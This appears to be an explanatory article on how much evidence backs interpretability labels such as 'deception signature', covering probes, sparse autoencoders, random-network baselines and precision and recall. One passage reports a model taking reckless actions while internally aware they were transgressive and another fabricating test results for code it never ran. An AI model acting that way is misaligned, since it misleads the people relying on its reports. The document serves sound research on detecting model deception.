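# Standards of evidence for diagnostic labels on neural network internals

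## What a label on a model's internals claims

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms those lists many times to predict the next word. The intermediate steps come from training rather than human design, and they have no names. When interpretability researchers find a pattern in the numbers that goes along with some kind of behaviour, they give it a label such as "deception", "evaluation awareness" (recognition that a test is under way) or "desperation". Using such a label implies that the pattern has something to do with the word's ordinary meaning. The strength of that claim depends on how people use the label.

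### The methods behind the labels

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand of them. Each list is called an activation, and one can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a fixed list of the same length. To project an activation onto a direction, researchers multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products, which gives a single score. For example, the activation (2, −1, 3) scores 5 on the direction (1, 0, 1).

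A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property from activations. A researcher might label a thousand film reviews as favourable or hostile, record the activations as the model reads them, and train the probe to predict the labels. A linear probe learns a direction in activation space and a cut-off score. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that a probe can only find a concept that someone has already thought of and can define well enough to label data for.

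A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set. Researchers don't specify the features in advance. A person or another language model labels each feature only after training, by looking at the passages on which it is most active. A feature active on "Lyon" and "Marseille" would probably be labeled "French cities". The rewriting loses some information, so a label on an SAE feature describes part of an approximation to the model's activations. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers put an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

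The remaining methods interfere with the network while it runs. Steering adds a direction to the activations to see how the output changes. Adding the "favourable" direction, for example, may make a review of a dull film warmer. Ablation removes or zeroes a direction or component to see what the model can no longer do. If the model still writes favourable reviews without the "favourable" direction, it can write them some other way. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different input. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, the researcher saves activations from the prompt "the capital of Italy is" and inserts them while the model processes "the capital of France is". If the swap moves the answer from "Paris" towards "Rome", the inserted activation contributes to the difference between the model's answers to the two prompts. The experiment can't show which activations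 matter for what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer must be a city.

### A "deception signature"

Consider an invented case. A research team has 400 transcripts of a model answering questions. In 200 of them the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's message, told the model to mislead the user, and it did. In the other 200 the model answered honestly. The team picks a layer, records the activation at the last token of each answer and computes the average for each group. Subtracting the honest average from the deceptive average gives a direction:

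*w* = *μ*(deceptive) − *μ*(honest)

This method is common. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a comparison of deception detectors, includes it as the "mass-mean probe", which classifies an answer as deceptive when its score on *w* passes a threshold. The invented team projects its 400 transcripts onto *w*, finds that the deceptive ones score higher, and calls the direction a "deception signature".

The arithmetic is fine. The trouble is that the same arithmetic gives a direction for any two piles of transcripts, whatever distinguishes them.

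The deceptive and honest transcripts could differ in topic. If the deceptive ones are about insider trading and the honest ones about cooking, *w* may be a finance direction. The transcripts could also differ in tone. In *Position*, a critique of research on human-like failures in AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) write that a deception probe may react to high-stakes vocabulary, villainous personas, role-play and negative sentiment. They ran two published probes on honest material that superficially resembles deception, including open sarcasm and an actor rehearsing a deceptive line, and the probes often flagged it as deceptive.

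In the invented data, every deceptive transcript also begins with an instruction to mislead, so a direction that tracked only that instruction would separate the two groups perfectly. Real datasets have this flaw too. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models, some from the default assistant and some from personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They found that one could tell from the system prompt alone which answers were false, so they built a second version of the dataset that puts the true and the false answer under the same persona prompt. Several earlier lie detectors had learned from data with the same problem. All eight earlier probes they tested failed at least one of three checks for whether a probe tracks a stand-in for truth, such as how probable an answer is or whether it complies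 with an instruction.

Length is another possible confound, because a cover story usually takes more words than a plain answer, and an activation at the last token can carry information about how much text came before it.

In high dimensions, chance alone can produce a direction that almost perfectly separates the activations used to compute it. Suppose 400 activations, each with 4,096 entries of independent noise with variance 1, unrelated to honesty, are split at random into two groups of 200. The direction is the difference between the two groups' averages. Each entry of that difference has variance 1/200 + 1/200 = 0.01, so its length is about √(4,096 × 0.01) = 6.4. Projected onto this direction, the two groups sit roughly 6.4 standard deviations apart, but the gap vanishes on fresh activations. Real activations are far from independent noise, which shrinks the effect, but a score on the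 same transcripts that produced the direction is still very weak evidence.

Testing on held-out transcripts deals with this problem, but not with the team's freedom to choose among signatures. Suppose the team tries 60 layers and three ways of selecting tokens, which makes 180 candidate signatures, and tests each on 50 deceptive and 50 honest held-out transcripts. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random deceptive transcript scores above a random honest one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC of a worthless signature would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the best of 180 independent worthless signatures would typically reach about 0.66. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the signatures are not independent and the true inflation would be smaller, but a reader who sees only the winning layer cannot correct for it. Gupta and colleagues point out that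 published deception probes differ in which tokens they use, with some using only the final token and others the complete response, and that averaging over a long answer can hide a short lie.

### Five claims under one name

Suppose the team has dealt with all of that and still wants to call its direction a deception signature. The name could stand for any of five claims, each more ambitious than the one before:

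1. The score correlates with deception. On average, deceptive transcripts score higher.
2. An observer can read deception off the score, transcript by transcript, on similar data that the team has not used before.
3. The model uses the pattern. Change it, and the model's behaviour changes.
4. The pattern plays the role that its name suggests, so that it helps to produce deception in particular.
5. A high score diagnoses deception in a new case, where nobody knows the answer in advance.

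Correlation does not establish readability, because a score can correlate with deception and still be nearly useless for judging any single answer. With 200 deceptive and 200 honest transcripts, a gap of 0.3 standard deviations between the group averages on fresh data is statistically solid (a *t* value of 3). Yet if the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the deceptive transcript in a random deceptive-honest pair has the higher score only 58% of the time.

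Information can be readable from a model's activations without the model using it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that a network represents from information that its later computations use, and cites models that encode linguistic properties their training task never required. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which sorts interpretability claims by a "causal ladder" borrowed from statistics, makes the same point using refusal, the behaviour of declining harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, because something earlier in the network could influence both the activations and the refusal.

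Intervention gets the team to the third claim, but it may not show whether the direction carries deception or obedience. Suppose the team ablates its direction and the model lies less. Either label would explain this result, because the system prompt ordered the lying in these transcripts, and a model that ignored its system prompt would also lie less. Hu and colleagues call this the gap between causal relevance and causal role, and they propose designing interventions for which the competing explanations predict different results. For example, the team could ablate the direction and tell the model to answer in French. The model should ignore that instruction if the direction carries obedience, and still answer in French if it carries deception.

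The fifth claim is the one people outside the laboratory care about, but the new case may be nothing like the 400 transcripts. For example, a sales agent built on the model may invent a delivery date to close a deal, even though nobody told it to lie. The team collected no unprompted lies of this kind, so the transcripts can't show whether the direction responds to them. How strongly a high score indicates deception also depends on how common deception is among the monitored answers.

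Some of the five claims can hold without others. Fever helps a doctor diagnose an infection although it does not cause the infection, and a direction with no causal role could still be a good alarm. Sharkey and colleagues accept that a merely correlated probe may be acceptable if the correlation carries over to the data on which people use it. They add that the high dimensionality of activations makes spurious correlations a considerable risk, so whether the correlation carries over needs its own test. The team should not establish one of the claims and then write as if it had established another. This happens almost by default with SAE features. An automatic description of a feature is typically accepted because it predicts when the feature will be active on new text. Joshi and colleagues class that as evidence of association, but readers tend to take the description as naming the concept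 that the feature stands for.

### Hypothesis and evidence

These labels matter now because they appear in the audits that developers carry out before releasing a model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless actions and that "interpretability analyses indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports pre-release tests, lists findings under names such as "fabrication awareness" and "awareness of wrongdoing", and concludes that none of them indicates a significant misalignment concern. By November, such labels were also being scored numerically. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos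 5.2, which show that a judge scored the model's internal "evaluation awareness" at 6 or more out of 10 in 43% of audit transcripts. A score of 6 is the level at which the readouts connect that state to a concrete choice.

In one of the September findings, an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 wrote two strategies for a computer game and reported that one of them "wins decisively" in its test runs. The chat had no means of running code, and the transcript alone is enough to establish that no runs took place. The label "fabrication awareness" adds the claim that the model internally registered the report as false. The evidence for this claim comes from a natural language autoencoder, a system that turns activations into English sentences. Its output for those tokens included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". The claim of awareness is therefore only as reliable as the autoencoder's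 readings, and it is the claim that matters for judging whether the model deceived or merely erred.

A label can be useful before anyone has validated it, provided people treat it as a hypothesis. Used this way, "deception signature" means roughly "look here first", and a wrong label may waste a week of a researcher's time. The label becomes evidence once someone trusts a model more or less because of its score on that signature, and a mistake can then affect the decision that follows. Sharkey and colleagues write that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses about which components might be causally linked to a concept, and that conflating hypotheses with conclusions has been "regrettably" common in their field. Gupta and colleagues draw a similar line between exploratory and confirmatory studies. They object only when researchers report exploratory findings as confirmation,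 and they accept that even purely behavioural evidence can justify monitoring or a follow-up investigation.

By that standard, the invented team may already use its direction to choose which conversations to read. It could score a month of real conversations and read the fifty highest-scoring ones by hand. If most of them turned out to be sarcasm or fiction, the team would have spent only an afternoon and learned something about its label. But it could not yet write in a release report that the model showed low levels of internal deception. That statement relies on the fifth claim in its most demanding form, because a low score is reassuring only if the team knows how often real deception scores low.

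## Baselines from networks with nothing to find

Before the invented team checks how often real deception scores low, it can run an easier check by repeating its analysis on a language model with random weights. This model has learned nothing and writes gibberish, so it cannot deceive anyone. It still turns every transcript into activations, so the team can compute group averages, a direction and scores exactly as before. If the random network yields a "deception signature" that separates the transcripts just as well, the original result gives no reason to think that training taught the team's original model anything about deception. Researchers call a comparison system in which they know the labelled thing is absent a null model.

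### The salmon in the scanner

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes the best-known null model in brain research, an MRI scan of a dead salmon. During the scan, the researchers showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They tested 8,064 voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan, for a signal that changed while the photographs were on display. Sixteen voxels passed at p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity.

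A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance is at work. A threshold of 0.001 lets through about one false hit per thousand tests, so 8,064 tests should give about eight. Neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, so false hits tend to cluster, and sixteen hits is not surprising.

Statisticians have two standard remedies. One limits the family-wise error rate, the chance of any false hit in the whole set of tests. Its simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The other limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false hits among all hits. Under either correction the salmon had no active voxels, even when Bennett and colleagues relaxed the permitted rate from 5% to 25%. Every major brain-imaging package included these corrections, but researchers often didn't use them. In the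 journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues checked five journals and found that between 60% and 75% of the relevant papers from 2008 had used one.

The same mistake is easy to make with a neural network. Suppose a researcher takes a model with 12 layers, reduces the activations at each layer to 20 principal components (the directions along which they vary most) and tests all 240 components for a correlation with deception at p < 0.05. Even if none of them is related to deception, the researcher should expect 240 × 0.05 = 12 false positives. If the tests are independent, the chance of getting none is 0.95 to the power 240, or about 1 in 220,000. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold for each test to about 0.0002. Without it, the researcher would probably interpret chance correlations as evidence that particular layers represent deception.

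*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) includes a chart like this from a network with random weights. The network has the architecture of BERT, an early language model from Google, and the inputs were 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. Some combinations of layer and component correlated with whether the review was favourable, at p < 0.05 without correction for multiple tests. According to the paper, a correction should remove these correlations. But a probe trained on the same random activations also predicted the sentiment of reviews it had not seen, and correcting for multiple tests would not change that result.

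The probe succeeds because a random network gives each word a random vector that stays the same every time the word appears. The average over a sentence therefore keeps some information about which words occurred, and a probe can learn that the vector for "awful" goes with hostile reviews. Chance is too weak a baseline for a probe like this, so the useful comparison is with other random networks.

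### Testing against random networks

Researchers had run similar comparisons on image classifiers years earlier. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered for a classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, working down from the top layer, and redrew the maps at each stage. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same maps even when every weight was random. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had only memorised arbitrary answers. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced strikingly similar pictures. Plain gradient maps and GradCAM changed as they should in both tests.

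The result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed, because its maps highlighted the object that the network had learned to use. In a photograph of a single bird, there is little to highlight except the bird, so a good explanation and a worthless one can look alike.

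*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a general test. The researcher picks one number that sums up the finding, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out data, and computes it for the trained network. Then the researcher makes B randomised copies of the network, runs the complete analysis on each and computes

*p* = (1 + number of null scores at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

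The extra 1s count the real network along with the B random copies. If it were no different from them, its score would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 ranks, so it would rank first with probability 1/(B + 1). With B = 20, a real network that beats every random copy gets p = 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one copy matches it, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. With B = 100, three copies can match it and p is still only 4/101, or about 0.040.

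For this to work, the researcher has to run the complete analysis, including any search, on every copy. The invented team chose its signature from 180 candidates, so it should also search all 180 on each random network and keep the best one. Otherwise it would be comparing the best of 180 candidates with candidates that were not selected that way.

The paper applies the test to three probes, with 100 random networks for each:

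- **Sentiment.** On 1,000 IMDb sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin. None of them was statistically distinguishable from the probes on random networks, though later layers showed an upward trend.
- **Parts of speech.** Probes learned to tag words as nouns, verbs and so on in 500 sentences. Only the middle layers of the trained BERT beat the random networks.
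- **Geography.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small open model Pythia-160m. This time the random networks kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before its first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers improved slightly on the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations.

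The geography result would support a claim that the model's layers add something to the map. It also shows why a researcher should report the size of a gap as well as its significance. Random copies of a network tend to have nearly identical scores, so a modest improvement over them can amount to many standard deviations.

The sentiment result shows that accuracy far above chance from a linear probe on averaged activations does not distinguish a network that has learned about sentiment from one that has not. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment.

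### Sparse autoencoders without the learning

SAEs have more freedom than probes because they find their own features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia family of models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions of each. In one version they replaced every weight with random numbers of matching mean and variance, and in another they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. A third was the network before its first training step. In the last, a control, they gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector, which removed even the information about which token it was.

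For each SAE they sampled 100 features and had a language model describe each one. To test a description, they gave a language model passages with some tokens marked, and it had to judge from the description alone whether the marks fell where the feature was active. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the AUROC curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, and the control was near chance. On the smallest models the random versions scored lower, which fits a 2023 finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separate trained from random single-layer networks.

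In one of their examples, a feature from a fully random network responded to the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The feature's automatic description was nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. A researcher who read only that description might think the network had a concept of authority.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores did not show. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In random networks, most features were active mainly on one token or a few. In trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, and some features were both widely spread and well described. Heap and colleagues therefore claim that a good average score is insufficient evidence of learned computation, not that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. They tested this claim on a single family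 of models with one set of training text.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomized part of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which decides which features are active, and a decoder, which holds the direction of each feature. They froze the decoder at random values in one baseline and the encoder in another. In a third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles.) If the usual scores depend on finding real features, the ordinary SAE should score much higher than all three baselines.

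These are the scores for one common type of SAE, with 73,728 features, on a middle layer of Google's open model Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Variation in activations explained | Accuracy of a probe on one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

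The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automatic descriptions, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs. Their main comparison takes the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. In their significance tests, across two models and three layers, the trained SAE explained more variation in all 30 comparisons. It also did better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each test used only three training runs, so some of the remaining ties may be due to a lack of data.

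The causal editing score measures how well an edit changes one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. It averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is only slightly better than that.

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE overall, but it is also the least random of the three baselines. Training can still change its directions substantially, because a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach 0.6 with a target at right angles to that starting point. At Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 purely random directions would typically reach about 0.1. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, probing accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and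 causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68, so learning within the looser limit does not fully explain the baseline's performance.

Their other experiment is a clearer test because the true features are known. They built artificial activations from 3,200 features, some common and most rare, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. The artificial features occurred independently of each other, unlike real ones, and Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic data to be harder. They describe the work as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

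If "deception" is the label on an SAE feature, neither a convincing description nor a good reconstruction score shows that the model learned that feature. Comparing against random versions takes more compute for an SAE than for a probe. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU to train each SAE, so a test with 20 random versions would take about ten days.

### Random labels

A researcher can also keep the network unchanged and randomise the labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For comparison, they created a control task that assigns each word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech, so "cat" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising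 its tag.

A linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with a small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the more powerful one. The more powerful probe could evidently have learned almost any tagging scheme, so its extra 0.1 points on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo.

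The invented team could apply this idea by assigning "deceptive" or "honest" at random to each of its system prompts, training the probe on some of the transcripts and testing it on others that share the same prompts. High accuracy would mean that the probe can recognise individual prompts, so its success with the real labels might also come from recognising prompts. Shuffling the labels across individual transcripts would not reveal this, because a probe cannot learn anything from such labels that applies to new transcripts.

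A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, but they have drawn criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table solves the control task for every word in the training data, and that such a task may look nothing like natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the control score measures the probe alone. When its experiments replaced the trained network with a random one, control accuracy fell substantially, so the score also depends on how well the network preserves the identity of words. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the network. Hewitt and Liang's data also suggest that the network matters, since their linear probe did better on the control task with an untrained network (about 76%) than with ELMo's second layer (about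 65%).

### Choosing a null

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several ways to build a null baseline and recommends that researchers report which one they used. Each method removes different structure and therefore tests a different claim.

| Null | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Does the finding depend on anything the network learned? |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Do the layers add anything to the learned word vectors? |
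| One block of layers reinitialised | Does the finding depend on what that block learned? |
| Activations rotated at random | Does the finding depend on particular neurons or directions? |
| Labels shuffled | Would the analysis find a pattern for any labels at all? |
| Early training checkpoint | Had the network already learned enough for this before the behaviour appeared? |

A poorly chosen baseline can make the test meaningless. Rotating the activations preserves every distance and angle between them, so a linear probe retrained on the rotated activations can do exactly as well as before. Rotation is therefore a useless null for the claim that a linear probe can decode some property, although it is a sensible one for a claim about a single neuron. Reinitialising one block gives the layers above it inputs unlike any they received in training, so a finding may disappear because of the general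 damage to the network.

Shuffled labels are the weakest null for the invented team. The team could use them to detect a signature that came from noise or from the search through 180 candidates, but a direction that tracked finance would pass easily, because the finance transcripts carry the "deceptive" label. The random network is more informative here because it also preserves the difference between words about insider trading and words about cooking. It would probably separate the two groups too, and the team would learn that its signature might require only differences in vocabulary.

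### Are random networks really empty?

A random network is arguably a poor stand-in for a dead salmon. The fish's active voxels were noise, and a second scan would presumably have put them elsewhere. By contrast, a sentiment probe on a random BERT works on new reviews, because the activations still encode the words, which carry sentiment. Adebayo and colleagues concede that randomly initialised networks have non-trivial representations. Heap and colleagues suggest that an SAE on a random network may accurately describe a simple computation, in which the network passes on the structure of its input. In their illustration, the input is a mixture of a few active features, *x* = *Dz*. Multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, so the same features are active and only their directions change.

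The objection is correct. When a trained network ties with a random one, sentiment is readable from the activations of both, but it is a mistake to take this as evidence that the trained network has worked out the sentiment. That claim depends on how much the trained network adds to the random baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the mistake as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim. It also warns against concluding that the layers that failed the test in its part-of-speech experiment lack grammatical information, since much of that information was already in the embeddings.

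Equal scores from the trained and random networks don't matter if the team only wants to flag suspicious transcripts, though a simple word-based classifier might then do the same job with less computation. But the name "deception signature" suggests something about the model's own state, and a random network has no such state, so equal scores mean the team has so far learned only about its transcripts.

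A trained network may have a property even if an untrained network scores just as well on the probe, and it may take a second measure to show the difference. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe tagged parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy from ELMo's second layer and 96.3% from an untrained network. Although the accuracies were nearly equal, the probe's selectivity was 31.4 points on ELMo and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained network relied more on memorising words, while the probe on ELMo had to use something the model had learned.

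To claim that its model learned to represent deception, the team needs a measure on which the trained network beats a random one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls even this "a low bar" and raises a larger concern, that several incompatible explanations may clear it equally well. Training teaches a model about finance, sarcasm, role-play and obedience to instructions, so a direction that tracks any of these can beat a random network. The p-value would be the same whatever the team called its direction, because the label isn't used in the calculation.

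## Whether the name fits what the feature responds to

The most direct way to test a feature's name is to check whether the feature is active where the name implies it should be and inactive elsewhere.

### How features get their names

A feature's name usually comes from a short description of the passages that activate it most. To score the description, researchers give it to another language model along with new passages, and the model predicts where the feature will be active.

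*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes several ways to score a feature's description. In detection, a model uses the description to pick out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, which Heap and colleagues used on random networks, the model judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. Surprisal scoring measures whether the description helps a language model predict the text of activating passages. Fuzzing can overrate a description that names the right word but not the right context. If a feature responds to "bank" only when it means a riverbank, the description "the word 'bank'" will still identify the right tokens. Detection is more likely to reveal this mistake, because many passages about money contain the word but don't activate the feature.

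A vague description can also score well. In *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), one feature was active on phrases such as "said in a statement" and "said in an email". Its catch-all description, which included speech attribution and prepositional phrases, scored 0.84 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing. Almost any English passage contains a prepositional phrase, so the description, taken literally, excludes very little text. The test's active examples also came only from the upper half of the feature's activations, where a description is most likely to fit.

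Proposed monitoring systems already use labels made this way. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, built a monitor that reads an AI agent's activations before each action and estimates whether the agent needs an external tool and how risky the action is. A language model labels a few selected features from their top examples, so that an auditor can trace a warning to a named feature. If a feature is named "credentials", the auditor needs to know how often it fires on something else.

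### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a name fits a feature. Precision is the share of the feature's firings in which the named thing is present. Recall is the share of cases of the named thing in which the feature fires.

Imagine an SAE feature whose twenty strongest passages are all scam emails. A language model reads them and names the feature "deception". The researchers then check 1,000 new passages, 100 of which contain deception of some kind:

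| | Feature fires | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception present | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Deception absent | 2 | 898 | 900 |

Precision is 18/20 (90%), but recall is 18/100 (18%). The feature does not activate on white lies or false alibis. The top examples could not have shown this because they include only passages that activate the feature.

Plain accuracy hides the problem too. The feature agrees with its name on 916 of the 1,000 passages, but a feature that never fired would agree on 900. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) warns against accuracy because SAE features are inactive far more often than active, and instead uses the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Here F1 is 0.30. If the 18 deceptive passages the feature fires on are all scam emails, and the sample contains 20 scam emails, the narrower name "scam emails" would fit much better,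 with 90% precision and 90% recall.

Many papers swap precision and recall because they treat the description as a predictor of the feature, though F1 is the same either way. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) uses the swapped terms when it warns that overly broad explanations have good recall and poor precision, and that an early automated score depended disproportionately on recall. "Deception" is an overly broad name for a feature that responds to scam emails.

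Names drawn from top examples can also be too narrow. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports average precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.64 for its descriptions, again with the terms swapped. The descriptions covered only 64% of the examples on which the features were active. The paper attributes this to the descriptions focusing on the strongest examples, while the test included weaker ones.

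### One neuron, three meanings

A name can fit every example a researcher looks at and still be wrong. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied neurons in BERT's final layer by reading the ten sentences that activated each one most. Among Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, its top examples described dated events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In novels, they described people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

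Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were top examples and which were random. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, but in only 4 of 29 random sets. Both also found a pattern for 27 of 33 random directions, which aren't expected to represent anything. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences in its representation space. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest out in any direction tend to come from the same cluster and have something in common. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, so the cluster farthest out differs between datasets. Some directions did have a more consistent meaning, with certain words becoming more or less frequent along their whole length, though often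 within only one dataset. The paper recommends testing every interpretation on several datasets.

### Coffee and coffins

Researchers turned to SAEs partly because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, but SAE features can also be given the wrong name. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined public SAEs for Meta's open model Llama 3.1, with feature descriptions written by a language model. The name "mentions of coffee and related terms" fit one feature in layer 18. The feature responded to coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese, and its activation was stronger the more closely a sentence related to coffee. It did not respond to some specialist terms, such as "ristretto" and "portafilter".

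Another feature, in layer 29, was named "references to coffee" but responded to the token "coff", so it also fired on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket" instead of "coffin". The steering result therefore matched where the feature fired rather than its name. A "Morocco" feature responded to the token "mor", and a feature named for exposure to hazards or influential experiences fired on photographic exposure.

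In ordinary text, "coff" probably begins "coffee" far more often than "coffin", so the name could pass a test on random passages, but its precision would drop sharply on a collection of obituaries. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample, so their study shows that such misnaming happens but not how common it is.

### Silent where it should fire

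Low recall is harder to notice than low precision, because researchers rarely read the passages where a feature does not activate. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues looked for missed cases in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using a property with an objective answer, the first letter of a word. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a feature that appears to mean "starts with S" has an F1 score of 0.81. But it does not activate on "short", even though the model can spell the word. A different feature that responds to variants of "short" activates instead.

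Chanin and colleagues found that ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's tendency to name S as the word's first letter. When they removed the feature's component along the "starts with S" direction before ablating it, the ablation had no significant effect. The "short" feature had taken over the role of the general "starts with S" feature for this word, which they call feature absorption.

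An SAE feature can miss cases that fit its name because training pushes the SAE to keep few features active at once. An SAE could represent "short" with two features, one for the word and one for its first letter, but fewer features are active if the word feature also represents the first letter and the first-letter feature stays off. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. One was active 25% of the time, and another was active 5% of the time, always together with the first. After training, the SAE's unit for the first feature switched off whenever the second was active. The unit had perfect precision but missed a fifth of the cases where the first feature was active.

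"A Is for Absorption" found absorption, where a general feature fails to fire on cases that a more specific feature covers, in every language-model SAE it tested. It tested hundreds, and changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not get rid of the problem. A general "deception" feature could fail in the same way. If insider trading is common enough in the training text to get its own feature, the deception feature may not fire on transcripts that involve insider trading.

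Rewording a passage can also switch a feature off. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* highest-scoring features for each activation. They paraphrased texts on which a feature was active and measured how often it stayed active. On GPT-2, common features stayed active at least 95% of the time. For rare features, active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, that rate fell from 65.0% to 58.5% as SAE size and *k* increased together.

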